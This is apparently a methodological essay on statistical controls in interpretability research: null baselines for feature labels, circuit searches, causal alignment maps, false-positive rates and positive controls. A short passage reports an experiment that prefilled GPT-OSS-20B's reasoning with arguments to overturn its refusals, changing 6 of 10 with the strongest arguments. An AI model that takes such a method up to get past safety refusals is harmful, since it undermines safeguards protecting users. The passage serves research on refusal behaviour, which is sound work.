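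If a feature has a higher correlation than the best features of random dictionaries, the researcher has evidence for an association. To claim that the feature also controls behaviour, she needs to compare the effects of interventions, for example by also steering with the best feature from each random dictionary, using an edit of the same size. If she chose her feature for its attribution or steering effect, she must choose the control features the same way.

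### The search for a label

Researchers searched over labels before language models could write them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described a neuron with a logical formula such as "water and not blue", and searched for the formula that best matched the neuron's activity. Longer formulas fit better, partly because there are more of them to choose from. With 1,000 concepts and the connectives "and", "or" and "and not", there are about 9 billion ways to write a formula of three concepts. For an unrelated feature measured on 1,000 texts, the best single concept would reach a correlation of about 0.10 by chance. The best three-concept formula could average up to about 0.21, though overlap between formulas would lower this. A researcher can account for this by running the same search, with the same maximum formula length, on the control features.

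When a language model writes the label, researchers can't count the alternatives it might have written, but they can repeat the procedure on random dictionaries. They give the model the top texts for the best feature of each random dictionary, with the same prompt and number of attempts, and score those labels too. The number of attempts matters because some pipelines keep the best of several. Heap and colleagues describe a system that generates multiple explanations from different subsets of a neuron's top examples and uses the highest-scoring ones to train a labelling model that needs less compute.

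Suppose a model writes several labels for a feature, each with a true accuracy of 0.80, and the researcher scores each label on 100 texts. Each score has a standard error of 0.04, so if the errors were independent, the best of five labels would score about 0.85 and the best of 20 about 0.87. Rescoring only the top-scoring label on new texts removes this inflation.

However, new texts don't help if they are too easy to tell apart. In the interpretability test that Korznikov and colleagues used, half of the 100 texts activated the feature and the other half were random texts that didn't. One feature from a random transformer was active on the word "small", and the language model's label for it began "Adjectives describing size". That label would do well against random texts, because few of them mention size. The researcher would have to include texts with "large" or "tiny" to discover that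 the feature responds to the word "small" and not to the idea of size.

A researcher can also swap labels between features and score each feature with another's label. A vague label, such as "nouns in various contexts", may fit many features about equally well, so its score will stay close to the original after the swap. If a label's score falls to chance, the label describes something particular to its own feature. That could still be a single word, so the swap doesn't replace the harder texts.

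## Controls for circuits and causal alignments found by search

Many interpretability claims rest on interventions because correlations can't show whether a feature controls behaviour. An intervention can show that a set of components affects the output on the prompts a researcher tried, but it doesn't correct for selection if she chose that set because intervening on it worked.

Many of these claims concern a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The components are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers. A standard example of such a behaviour is indirect object identification, where a model has to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To run a circuit alone, researchers use *activation patching*, replacing the signal on every connection outside the circuit, often with the signal from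 a corrupted prompt that contains other names. The circuit is *faithful* if its output stays close to the full model's.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, enough to form about 10^527 different circuits of 200 connections. Search algorithms examine only a tiny fraction of these circuits, but they keep the connections that preserve the behaviour, so they tend to return a faithful circuit whether or not the network has a separate mechanism for the task. Selection is even more direct for an *alignment*, which maps a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm, because researchers often train the map to make interventions succeed.

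### Five tests of a finished circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models and covered repeating an earlier sequence (induction), identifying indirect objects, predicting a later year (greater-than) and completing Python documentation (docstring).

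Three of the tests ask whether a circuit is ideal:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1. The test uses the share of prompts on which the circuit wins.
- *Independence*: after removal of the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's. The test computes a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships, then compares it with the values it takes when one set of scores is in random order.
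- *Minimality*: every connection should matter. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record how much the score changes. Many repetitions show how much useless connections typically matter. A connection in the circuit counts as unnecessary if its effect exceeds significantly fewer than 90% of these reference effects, after a Bonferroni correction.

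The other two use random circuits. *Sufficiency* requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90% of them. *Partial necessity* requires that removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random circuit at least 90% of the time.

Both compiled circuits passed the three ideal tests. The results for the other four were mixed:

| Test | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
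|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (share of prompts won) | Fail (3%) | Fail (24%) | Fail (7%) | Fail (10%) |
| Independence (p-value) | Pass (0.67) | Fail (0.01) | Fail (0.000) | Fail (0.01) |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency: size of random circuits beaten, as a share of the model | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, against circuits from the rest of the model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
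| Partial necessity, against circuits from anywhere in the model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main text counts that circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the reference. The p-value of 0.000 comes from a formula that omits the added 1. About half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth in the indirect-object circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

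In the three ideal tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desired property, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject. Less data therefore makes passing easier. If a circuit beats the model on 5 of 20 prompts, the equivalence test gives p ≈ 0.13 and the circuit passes. If it beats the model on 25 of 100 prompts, the same share, p is about 0.001 and the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real departures from the null hypothesis. The induction circuit's pass on the independence test, from a dataset of 40 text sequences, is weaker evidence than the failures.

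The sufficiency test has the usual direction, but it takes the circuit as given and doesn't repeat the search that found it. With 100 random circuits, a candidate has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 0.05 level. Now suppose a researcher's "search" consists of drawing 100 random circuits and keeping the most faithful. Her winner fails only if at least five of the 100 new random circuits beat it, which means that the top five of all 200 are in the new group. The probability is

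(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.03.

A researcher who simply picked the best of 100 random circuits would pass the test 97% of the time. Passing shows only that a circuit isn't a typical random one, which is true of the result of any effective search.

Shi and colleagues also found that, when they patched with corrupted prompts, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This didn't happen when they set the removed signals to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

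### What a random circuit has to match

Random circuits can fail for trivial reasons, which makes the real one look impressive. Suppose a researcher draws 200 of GPT-2 small's connections at random. Information about the real prompt can reach the output only along an unbroken path. Each layer offers 36 ways into its attention heads (12 heads with three inputs each) and one way into its feed-forward part, and a path can use or skip either. If p = 200/32,491 is the chance of drawing any one connection, the expected number of complete paths is about

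p × [(1 + 36p)(1 + p)]^12 ≈ 0.07.

At least 93% of her random circuits will contain no complete path, so their output will be exactly the model's output on the corrupted prompt. Any circuit with a working path can outperform them. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by building random circuits from whole paths, generated by random walks from input to output.

Random walks can still include too few early heads. If each step is equally likely to follow any onward connection, a walk through GPT-2 small visits a given head in the last layer with probability 3/38 and one in the first layer with probability 3/445, about twelve times less often. If the task depends on early heads, random circuits will do badly because they contain so few of them. The researcher can fix this by requiring each random circuit to have the same number of heads in each layer as her circuit.

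Random circuits should also match the size of the circuit being tested, but a larger random circuit isn't necessarily harder to outperform. If a random circuit keeps each connection with probability 0.9, it contains all of a particular 100-connection circuit with probability 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. Shi and colleagues use this probability as a further check. If only the tested circuit's connections matter, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as it contains the whole circuit. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit did.

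Some components may be necessary for almost any task, for example because later layers depend on their output to identify words. A random circuit that leaves one out will fail at almost any task, so the circuit found by search will outperform it just by including that component. To prevent this, the researcher can remove each component in turn on unrelated prompts, note which removals hurt performance broadly, and put those components in every random circuit.

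The circuit found by search and the random circuits must also be run under the same rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between keeping only the connections the search selected and keeping every outgoing connection of any component where a selected connection starts. The looser rule raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so using it for the searched circuit but not for the random ones can greatly overstate the difference between them.

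### Rerunning a search for attention heads

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) repeated a circuit search on randomised data. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, prompts containing 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As. They asked the model for one of two words, neither of which was correct. The *count effect* is the change in the model's preference between the words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

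Their search had three stages:

1. Rank all 384 heads by their estimated contribution to the count effect and keep 192.
2. Intervene on each of these alone and keep 48.
3. Add heads to a set one at a time, up to 12, each time choosing the head that most improves the set's joint score.

The joint score averages two measures. One is the share of the count effect that disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero. The other is how closely the effect reappears when the heads' outputs are replaced with their averages from the opposite count.

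For four ways of ordering the symbols, the chosen sets had between 1 and 12 heads and removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2.0% to 6.9%. Li and colleagues also describe two stricter controls, one that draws from the 48 heads that reached the last stage and one that draws heads with outputs of similar size from the same layer. But none of these random sets comes from a search, whereas a search for 12 heads selects from about 2 × 10^22 possible sets.

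They therefore also ran a selection-matched null. Each prompt with a high count has a partner with a low count. In each of 99 trials, they tossed a coin for every pair to decide whether to swap its "high" and "low" labels. They then repeated the ranking, both shortlists, the greedy search and the stopping rule, and scored the resulting heads on separate prompts with labels swapped in the same way. The real search scored 2.69 and no trial reached that, so p = 1/100, the lowest value possible with 99 trials.

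This p-value covers every automated step of the search, but it mainly confirms that there was a count effect and is only weak evidence of how much of it the heads account for. The score equals the count effect times the share that the heads account for. In the real data, the count effect was about 3.2, and the heads accounted for about 84% of it. Swapping labels at random cancels most of the count effect. With 96 pairs, the number of prompts per count in the paper's main evaluation, the remaining difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, and a trial's score can't exceed that difference. Heads that accounted for only a third of the real effect would therefore score about 1.1 and probably pass.

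Dividing each score by the count effect in the same trial wouldn't solve this. The difference that remains after the swaps still comes from the symbol counts and probably passes through the same heads, so those heads could account for a large share of it too. To test whether the chosen heads are special, a researcher could run the same search on the heads the first search left out. If the second search does nearly as well, the effect is spread more widely than the first result suggests.

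Li and colleagues could apply their null only to the random ordering, because each of the other three orderings produces just one distinct prompt per count, and repeating that prompt adds no independent pairs. They also state that rejecting the null doesn't show that the mechanism is unique, and that their interventions identify what the heads write at the last position in the prompt, not complete paths through heads and feed-forward layers.

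A separate experiment gives better evidence about the heads. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers. They then tested them on a task in which the model reads 16 short reports and says whether one state, such as "open", has more support than another. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reading task itself. Because the eight heads were chosen without any reading prompts, luck on those prompts can't explain why removing them had a larger effect than removing random sets. However, as Li and colleagues point out, the heads may help to write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh evidence. Heads found by the same search on an unrelated yes-or-no task would be a suitable control.

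### Training a map to make swaps succeed

A circuit claim identifies which parts of a network matter, and a causal alignment adds the claim that those parts carry out a particular algorithm. A simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects first works out the order of the names. It then answers B if the order is ABAB ("A and B … A gave to") and A if the order is ABBA ("A and B … B gave to"). The order is the algorithm's intermediate variable, and the claim is that the network stores it somewhere.

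The usual test swaps this variable between two prompts:

1. Run both prompts and store the activations at one layer.
2. Use the alignment map to convert each set of activations to new coordinates, with some reserved for the variable.
3. Replace the first prompt's reserved coordinates with the second prompt's, convert back, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Check whether the output is the answer the algorithm gives when its own variable is swapped.

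*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. It needs a baseline because, if both orders are equally common, swaps that did nothing would still score 50% on a network that always solves the task. The two prompts have the same order in half of all swaps, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change.

Researchers train the map by gradient descent so that as many swaps as possible succeed, then measure its accuracy on new ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, *any* algorithm aligns perfectly with *any* network that meets five conditions:

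- There are countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions help explain why this is possible. If every input leaves distinct activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, it can set the activations to values that make the network produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

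Their experiments show that training can find such maps, even for networks that don't solve the task. They aligned the name-order algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was essentially 100% in *randomly initialised* models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. Simpler non-linear maps reached that accuracy later, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model.

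Flexible maps also changed a conclusion about where a network stores its variables. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggests the variables are no longer easy to reach there. Non-linear maps scored close to the maximum at all three layers.

### A control for the map

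A map's accuracy of 95% is uninformative unless the researcher knows how accurate the same kind of map is on a network that lacks the algorithm. A re-initialised network is one possible control. The researcher has to train its map with the same architecture, number of reserved coordinates, examples and training steps, because less training would lower the control's score and make the finding look stronger. The number of attempts must also match. Sutter and colleagues ran ten random seeds for the small network and reported both the best result and the average. If the researcher reports the best of ten, each control network also needs ten attempts.

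With 19 re-initialised networks as controls, a researcher can get a p-value as low as 0.05. But if every control scores 100%, as happens with the most flexible maps, the trained network can't do better, and p = 1 whatever it has learned. The test can distinguish the trained network from the controls only if the map is simple enough that some controls score below 100%.

Besides testing a random network, a researcher who wants to support one algorithm over another should fit the same class of map to a rival algorithm that gives the same answers through different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues also mention earlier work that adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to alignments. These tasks help measure how much a map can learn by itself.

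The theorem concerns unrestricted maps, while most causal alignment studies use linear ones. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't apply when the map must be linear, and they suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. In the largest language model they tested, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance over training, as a measure of the model's mechanism should.

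This is a good reason to require a linear map, but a linear map still needs a control. A standard linear map in 1,024 dimensions has about 524,000 free parameters. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so these too may have learned part of the task. A linear map can also miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these two errors, which is the dilemma in their title.

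Testing on new kinds of input also makes it harder for a map to score well by fitting details of its training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy on the test names was low, so it had probably learned something about particular names. This check is easy to run, and researchers can use it even when they have good reason to prefer a non-linear map.

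A valid alignment may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms that aligned with the same network, and several places in the network where one algorithm fitted. Because they enumerated all the candidates, these alternatives can't be accidents of an incomplete search. A researcher could not use a low p-value against random networks to choose among them.

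### Different settings, different circuits

In larger networks nobody can list every circuit, but researchers can change the settings of a search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They repeated the discovery procedure on 100 resamples of the prompts, and also varied the wording, the corruption and the scoring method. They found that small changes often produced very different circuits, and they suggest that researchers routinely report this variability.

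Mahale varied seven kinds of choice together when searching for circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used, as a stand-in for the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from early layers, and the second most common was that it came from late layers.

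The result of Mahale's comparison with random circuits depends on circuit size. Random circuits with the same mix of sizes as the real ones gave conflicting statements 68% of the time, slightly less often than the real ones did. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component, so the program always produces the same statement about it. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the conflict rate was 27% for real circuits and 42% for random ones. The search therefore finds circuits that are described more consistently than chance would predict, though an outside reader would still get conflicting accounts.

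Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation, so different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency ranges and a mixed control. The circuits differed between frequency ranges, but also between repeated runs on the same range. Connections found only with rare tokens usually helped with common ones too, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

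To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models on an artificial task in which one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised answer. They confirmed in six models that copying and recall relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. The smallest accuracy advantage it could reliably detect on the copying task was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller specialisation.

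Mahale replies that the circuits for indirect objects are not interchangeable, because they don't succeed on the same examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but their accuracies would produce almost all of this agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This low agreement is weaker evidence for different mechanisms than it appears. Mahale's smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to chance for a choice between two names. There is little reason to expect agreement between circuits that barely perform the task, whatever mechanism the full network uses. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and two such circuits would agree on about 90% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. For these circuits, a low kappa means only that their few errors fall on different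 examples, which can happen if two circuits share a mechanism but leave out different minor connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the search method and included circuits that performed the task poorly. A fairer test of whether two circuits share a mechanism would include only circuits that perform the task well and evaluate each under the conditions used to find the other.

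A researcher who tries several ablation methods or scoring rules and presents the clearest circuit has to count every setting she tried in her search family. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most of the repeated runs, which reduces the influence of any one run. The connections that are kept still have to be compared with their own null. If three runs each picked 1,600 connections at random from a network with as many connections as GPT-2 small, about 230 connections would appear in at least two of the runs.

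## Checking that the test works and reading a pass or a failure

A comparison with a null always produces a p-value, even if the researcher chose the wrong control or the score can't detect what she is looking for. Before trusting the result, she can run the same procedure on data where she knows the right answer.

### Running the procedure on data with no structure

The researcher first makes datasets that lack the claimed structure and runs the whole procedure on each one, from the search to the final p-value. At a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of them should pass.

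Suppose 5 out of 100 pass. The observed rate is exactly right, but the true rate could still be quite different. If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k passes is

C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k).

The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out the rates that make a count of 5 too surprising in either direction:

- At p = 0.0164, the probability of 5 or more passes is 2.5%. Lower rates make it smaller still.
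- At p = 0.1128, the probability of 5 or fewer passes is 2.5%. Higher rates make it smaller still.

With 5 passes in 100 runs, the interval for the false positive rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. A hundred runs would probably expose a test with a false positive rate of 24%, the rate Alve measured for shuffling after the choice, but they can't distinguish a correct test from one with twice the intended rate. With 50 passes in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 3.7% to 6.5%.

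Exact intervals matter most when the count is zero. Reblitz-Richardson tried to make GPT-OSS-20B comply with requests it normally refused by starting its reasoning with an argument that the request was acceptable. None of the seven refusals changed. A bootstrap resamples the observed results, so it can only produce zeros from seven zeros, and its interval had no width. The exact interval for the rate of changed refusals runs from 0 to 41%. In a later series that tested increasingly strong arguments, the strongest changed 6 of 10 refusals.

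The researcher also has to decide how to make the null datasets. If she uses the same shuffle as the test, the labels are exchangeable by construction. She can then find a bug, or a choice she forgot to repeat, but she can't find out whether the shuffle is wrong for her data. To check the shuffle, she needs null data that keep everything except the structure she claims to have found.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of whether a language model treats people with two identities differently from what the separate identities would predict. A common rule flags a pair of identities if the model's answers about that group are further from a reference point than its answers about either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above the reference on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above it on depression. Even with no interaction between the identities,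 Muslim women are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, more than either 3 or 4, so the rule flags them. Shuffling identities among people doesn't fix this, because it also removes the separate effects and so makes 5 points look extraordinary.

Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets that kept the separate effects but had no interactions. The rule, tested against shuffled identities, flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs. Null datasets made by shuffling identities would not have revealed this problem. Their own method, which fits the separate effects first and randomises only what remains, flagged 0.09 pairs per dataset when the answers were continuous. When they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, however, it flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets, because rounding creates small interactions. Similarly, a researcher who claims that a direction responds to a *combination*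 of negation and sentiment needs null data in which each has its own effect.

Rules that combine results from several layers need null runs of their own. Suppose a researcher says that a property first appears where three adjacent layers all pass at 0.05. For any particular three layers, the chance of a false positive is about 0.0001 if they are independent and 0.05 if they are copies of each other. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) uses this kind of rule to find where a model begins to identify the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket. A run of three produced far too many false positives in synthetic data with correlations like those between transformer layers, so the paper uses a run of five. It also reports the five-layer rule's error rate on its own shuffled data, with the same shuffle at every layer.

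### Planting structure of known strength

A procedure that never passes anything has a false positive rate of zero, so the researcher also has to measure power by planting structure of a known strength and counting how often the procedure finds it. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding patterns in DNA and RNA sequences, does this with every analysis. It simulates labels from five real feature columns and checks whether those five rank highest. A null result is informative only to the extent that the tool would have found a planted effect of similar size.

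In the earlier search through 2,000 candidates and 200 sentences, a correlation had to exceed 0.293 to pass the Bonferroni correction. Because atanh(r) is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√197, or 0.071, we can calculate the test's power, which is how often a candidate with a given true correlation would pass. A particular candidate would pass about 81% of the time if its true correlation were 0.35, about 54% if it were 0.30, and only about 8% if it were 0.20. If nothing passes, the researcher has fairly good evidence against a correlation of 0.35 but almost none against one of 0.20.

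Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured the false-report rate and power of a complete search. The search looks for properties of test questions, such as length, that go with a higher or lower error rate in a language model. It selects properties using about half the questions, then confirms those for which the model's error rate on the remaining questions still differs in the same direction by at least ten percentage points. They estimated the false-report rate from 50,000 shuffles of the model's errors, and power from 10,000 simulated datasets for each effect size.

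| Questions | Properties searched | Any false report when nothing is real | Power, 10-point difference | Power, 15-point difference | Difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | 10 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 2.6% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

If LongBench v2 contained one real difference of ten points, this search would be more than five times as likely to report something false as to report the real difference. This is partly because the search set its threshold using only 100 shuffled properties. With 1,000, the rate of false reports on LongBench v2 fell from 8.4% to 3.7%. The search confirmed nothing on either public benchmark, MuSiQue or LongBench v2, and Repantis and colleagues conclude only that they can't rule out differences of 5 to 15 points.

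The smallest sample that can give a significant result is usually much too small to detect an effect reliably. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses a signed-rank test to check whether ablating parts of a network changes a target's activation. With B inputs, the p-value can't fall below 2^(−B), so a significant result at one of the paper's corrected thresholds requires at least 13 inputs. If the effect occurs on half of the inputs, about 70 inputs are needed to detect it half the time.

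More inputs don't always help, either. The signed-rank test responds to the median of the pairwise averages of the changes. If a share ρ of inputs shows a large change, a random pair includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)². This exceeds one half only when ρ is above 0.29, so the test will miss an effect that appears in only a quarter of inputs, however many the researcher collects.

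Reblitz-Richardson used a similar calculation to avoid a wasted experiment, which would have repeated an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B with more prompts. The intervention had changed refusal erratically. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the time on the prompts concerned, so refusal had little room to rise. The interval for the main ratio ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and the saved results showed that no feasible number of prompts would narrow it enough.

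### A positive control that scored below the null

Planted structure may be simpler or cleaner than anything in a real network. A researcher should therefore also run the test on a real case where she has independent reasons to expect the structure, and check that the result beats the null.

Reblitz-Richardson did this when testing whether OLMo-3's refusal direction lies within a subspace for moral content. Three directions spanned the subspace, each separating texts with different moral content. The score was the length of a direction's projection onto the subspace, which ranges from 0 if the direction is perpendicular to the subspace to 1 if it lies inside. For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out moral directions one at a time and measured their projections the same way.

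At the last token before the model's reply, the held-out moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null threshold of 0.557 (the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations). Since even moral directions scored this low, a low score for the refusal direction at that token could not show that it lay outside the moral subspace.

The activations there occupy few effective dimensions, with a participation ratio of 14.7. A random direction in 14.7 dimensions typically has a projection of √(3/14.7), or 0.45, onto a three-dimensional subspace, which is about what the moral directions scored. This problem differs from the saturated nulls in Qwen and Llama because no single dimension dominated. Standardising the activations lowered the threshold only to 0.52.

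One remedy is to measure at another position, such as the tokens of the request itself, where the positive control behaved normally. Another is to use a different measure. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with a direction for moral judgement at the original position and found a cosine of about 0.10, against a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random pairs. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation between the two, but the result doesn't support that, because about 37% of random cosines would be at least this close to zero if they follow a bell curve. The test could only have detected a cosine above 0.41, so a moderate overlap remains possible.

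A low participation ratio is a useful warning, but the positive control is a better check of whether the test works. At the corresponding position in GPT-OSS-20B, the participation ratio was also very low, yet the moral directions scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so discarding the position because of its low dimensionality would have meant losing a measurement that worked.

### What a pass leaves open

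*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that rejected every null feature but often accepted features that a second test didn't support. The experimenters trained sparse autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used 60% of 1,200 text sequences for training the autoencoders, 20% for interpreting features and 20% for testing interventions. Each part was a continuous block of text, so the three contained different articles.

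They labelled each feature with the next word or word piece that was most over-represented when the feature was active. A feature's *enrichment* is the frequency of that token when the feature is active divided by its overall frequency, and a feature passed if this ratio exceeded 4. In each of the four layers, they also tested four null features:

- a random direction
- the direction of the most enriched feature, with its coordinates shuffled
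- the same direction with noise added
- a feature that was almost never active

All 16 null features failed, with enrichments of at most 1.2. This was an easy test, as the paper acknowledges, because the features used to make the noisy versions had enrichments of 137 to 187. Even if the 16 were independent draws from one population, zero passes would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to 21%. The null features also didn't go through a search, whereas the experimenters kept the 150 most enriched features in each layer.

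They then tested whether each of the 600 chosen features mattered for predicting its own token. They subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations and measured how much the prediction loss rose, both where that token came next (ΔL_C) and elsewhere (ΔL_other). The support statistic was

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference.

A feature counted as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Each feature had three controls from the same layer, with similar activation frequency and strength but different top tokens. The experimenters tested the controls on the original feature's token and took the majority result.

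Of the 600 features, 191 had tokens too rare in the third part of the data, and 4 had no suitable control. Among the remaining 405, ablation supported 45% of the enriched features (95% interval 29% to 58%) and 0.5% of the matched controls. The majority rule makes the control figure especially low. With one control per feature it was 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance. The comparison is still strong evidence that enrichment carries information about what a feature does, but more than half of the enriched features lacked support.

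Counting the untestable features as unsupported would lower the figure from 0.45 to 0.31. Most of these features share one token, the "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the second part of the data, all in one article, and never in the third part. The features' labels may describe that article more than anything general about the model.

An insensitive ablation test would also lower the figure of 0.45. If a share t of the features have a specific effect and the test detects each of these with probability s, it will support a share of about t × s. To estimate s, the experimenters ablated directions that should strongly affect the token's probability, based on the gradient of its score. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the enriched features, so t would be about 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. But the gradient directions may have stronger effects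 than ordinary features. If the test detects only half of the features that have a specific effect, t is about 0.80.

This positive control was faulty in Pythia-410M. In layer 8, for example, removing the gradient direction usually harmed the target token less than other tokens. The experimenters also tried the opposite intervention, activating features where they were normally silent. This supported 65% of the 405 features, and at least one of the two interventions supported 70%. Activation had no matched controls, so it is unclear how many arbitrary features would have passed.

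The experimenters fixed the main comparison before running any matched controls. They changed several parts of the procedure after seeing the first result, and they report all of these changes. The changes barely affected the main figure, which was 0.46 in the first run, but they lowered the rate for the controls, which had been 0.07.

The same paper also shows that a score may not depend on the claim being tested. The experimenters fitted a linear map from one Pythia model's activations to another's and accepted it if either its R² or the centred kernel alignment (CKA) between the models exceeded 0.5. They then rotated the map at random, which destroys the claimed correspondence. The median R² fell from 0.82 to −0.96, but CKA stayed at 0.61, and the rotated map still passed in three of four pairs of models. CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so collecting more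 data wouldn't fix the test.

Here a fixed threshold hid a problem that a randomisation test would have revealed, because p is always 1 for a score that the randomisation doesn't change. To solve the problem, the experimenters changed the first model's activations at one position, used the map to make the corresponding change in the second model, and compared the effects on the two outputs. The median correlation was 0.80 for the real map and −0.01 for the rotated one.

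### What a failure leaves open

When a finding fails, low power is the first explanation to check. Li and colleagues apply their selection-matched null only if the selection and evaluation data each contain at least eight distinct pairs. Otherwise, they record the target as not testable rather than as a failure. A narrow method can also miss real structure. As *Excess Separability* points out, a failed linear probe shows only that a property is not linearly readable at the layer and position tested.

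The control may also contain the structure the researcher is looking for. For example, random copies of BERT passed on sentiment information from the input words. Researchers should therefore report the trained network's score alongside the control's score and the score from guessing. If the trained network scores 80%, the random ones 78% and guessing 50%, a failure casts doubt only on the trained network's two-point lead over the random ones, not on the 28 points by which the random ones beat guessing.

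A result can also fail because the researcher corrected for candidates that nobody would have reported. The best correlation in the invented search, 0.29, had a p-value of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ and narrowly failed after correction for 2,000 candidates, 400 of which concerned sentence length. If she included sentence length only to check the code, and would never have reported it as a discovery, the family has 1,600 candidates and the corrected p-value is 0.0496, which narrowly passes. But she has to decide this before seeing the results, because dropping 400 candidates to make a finding pass is another form of selection.

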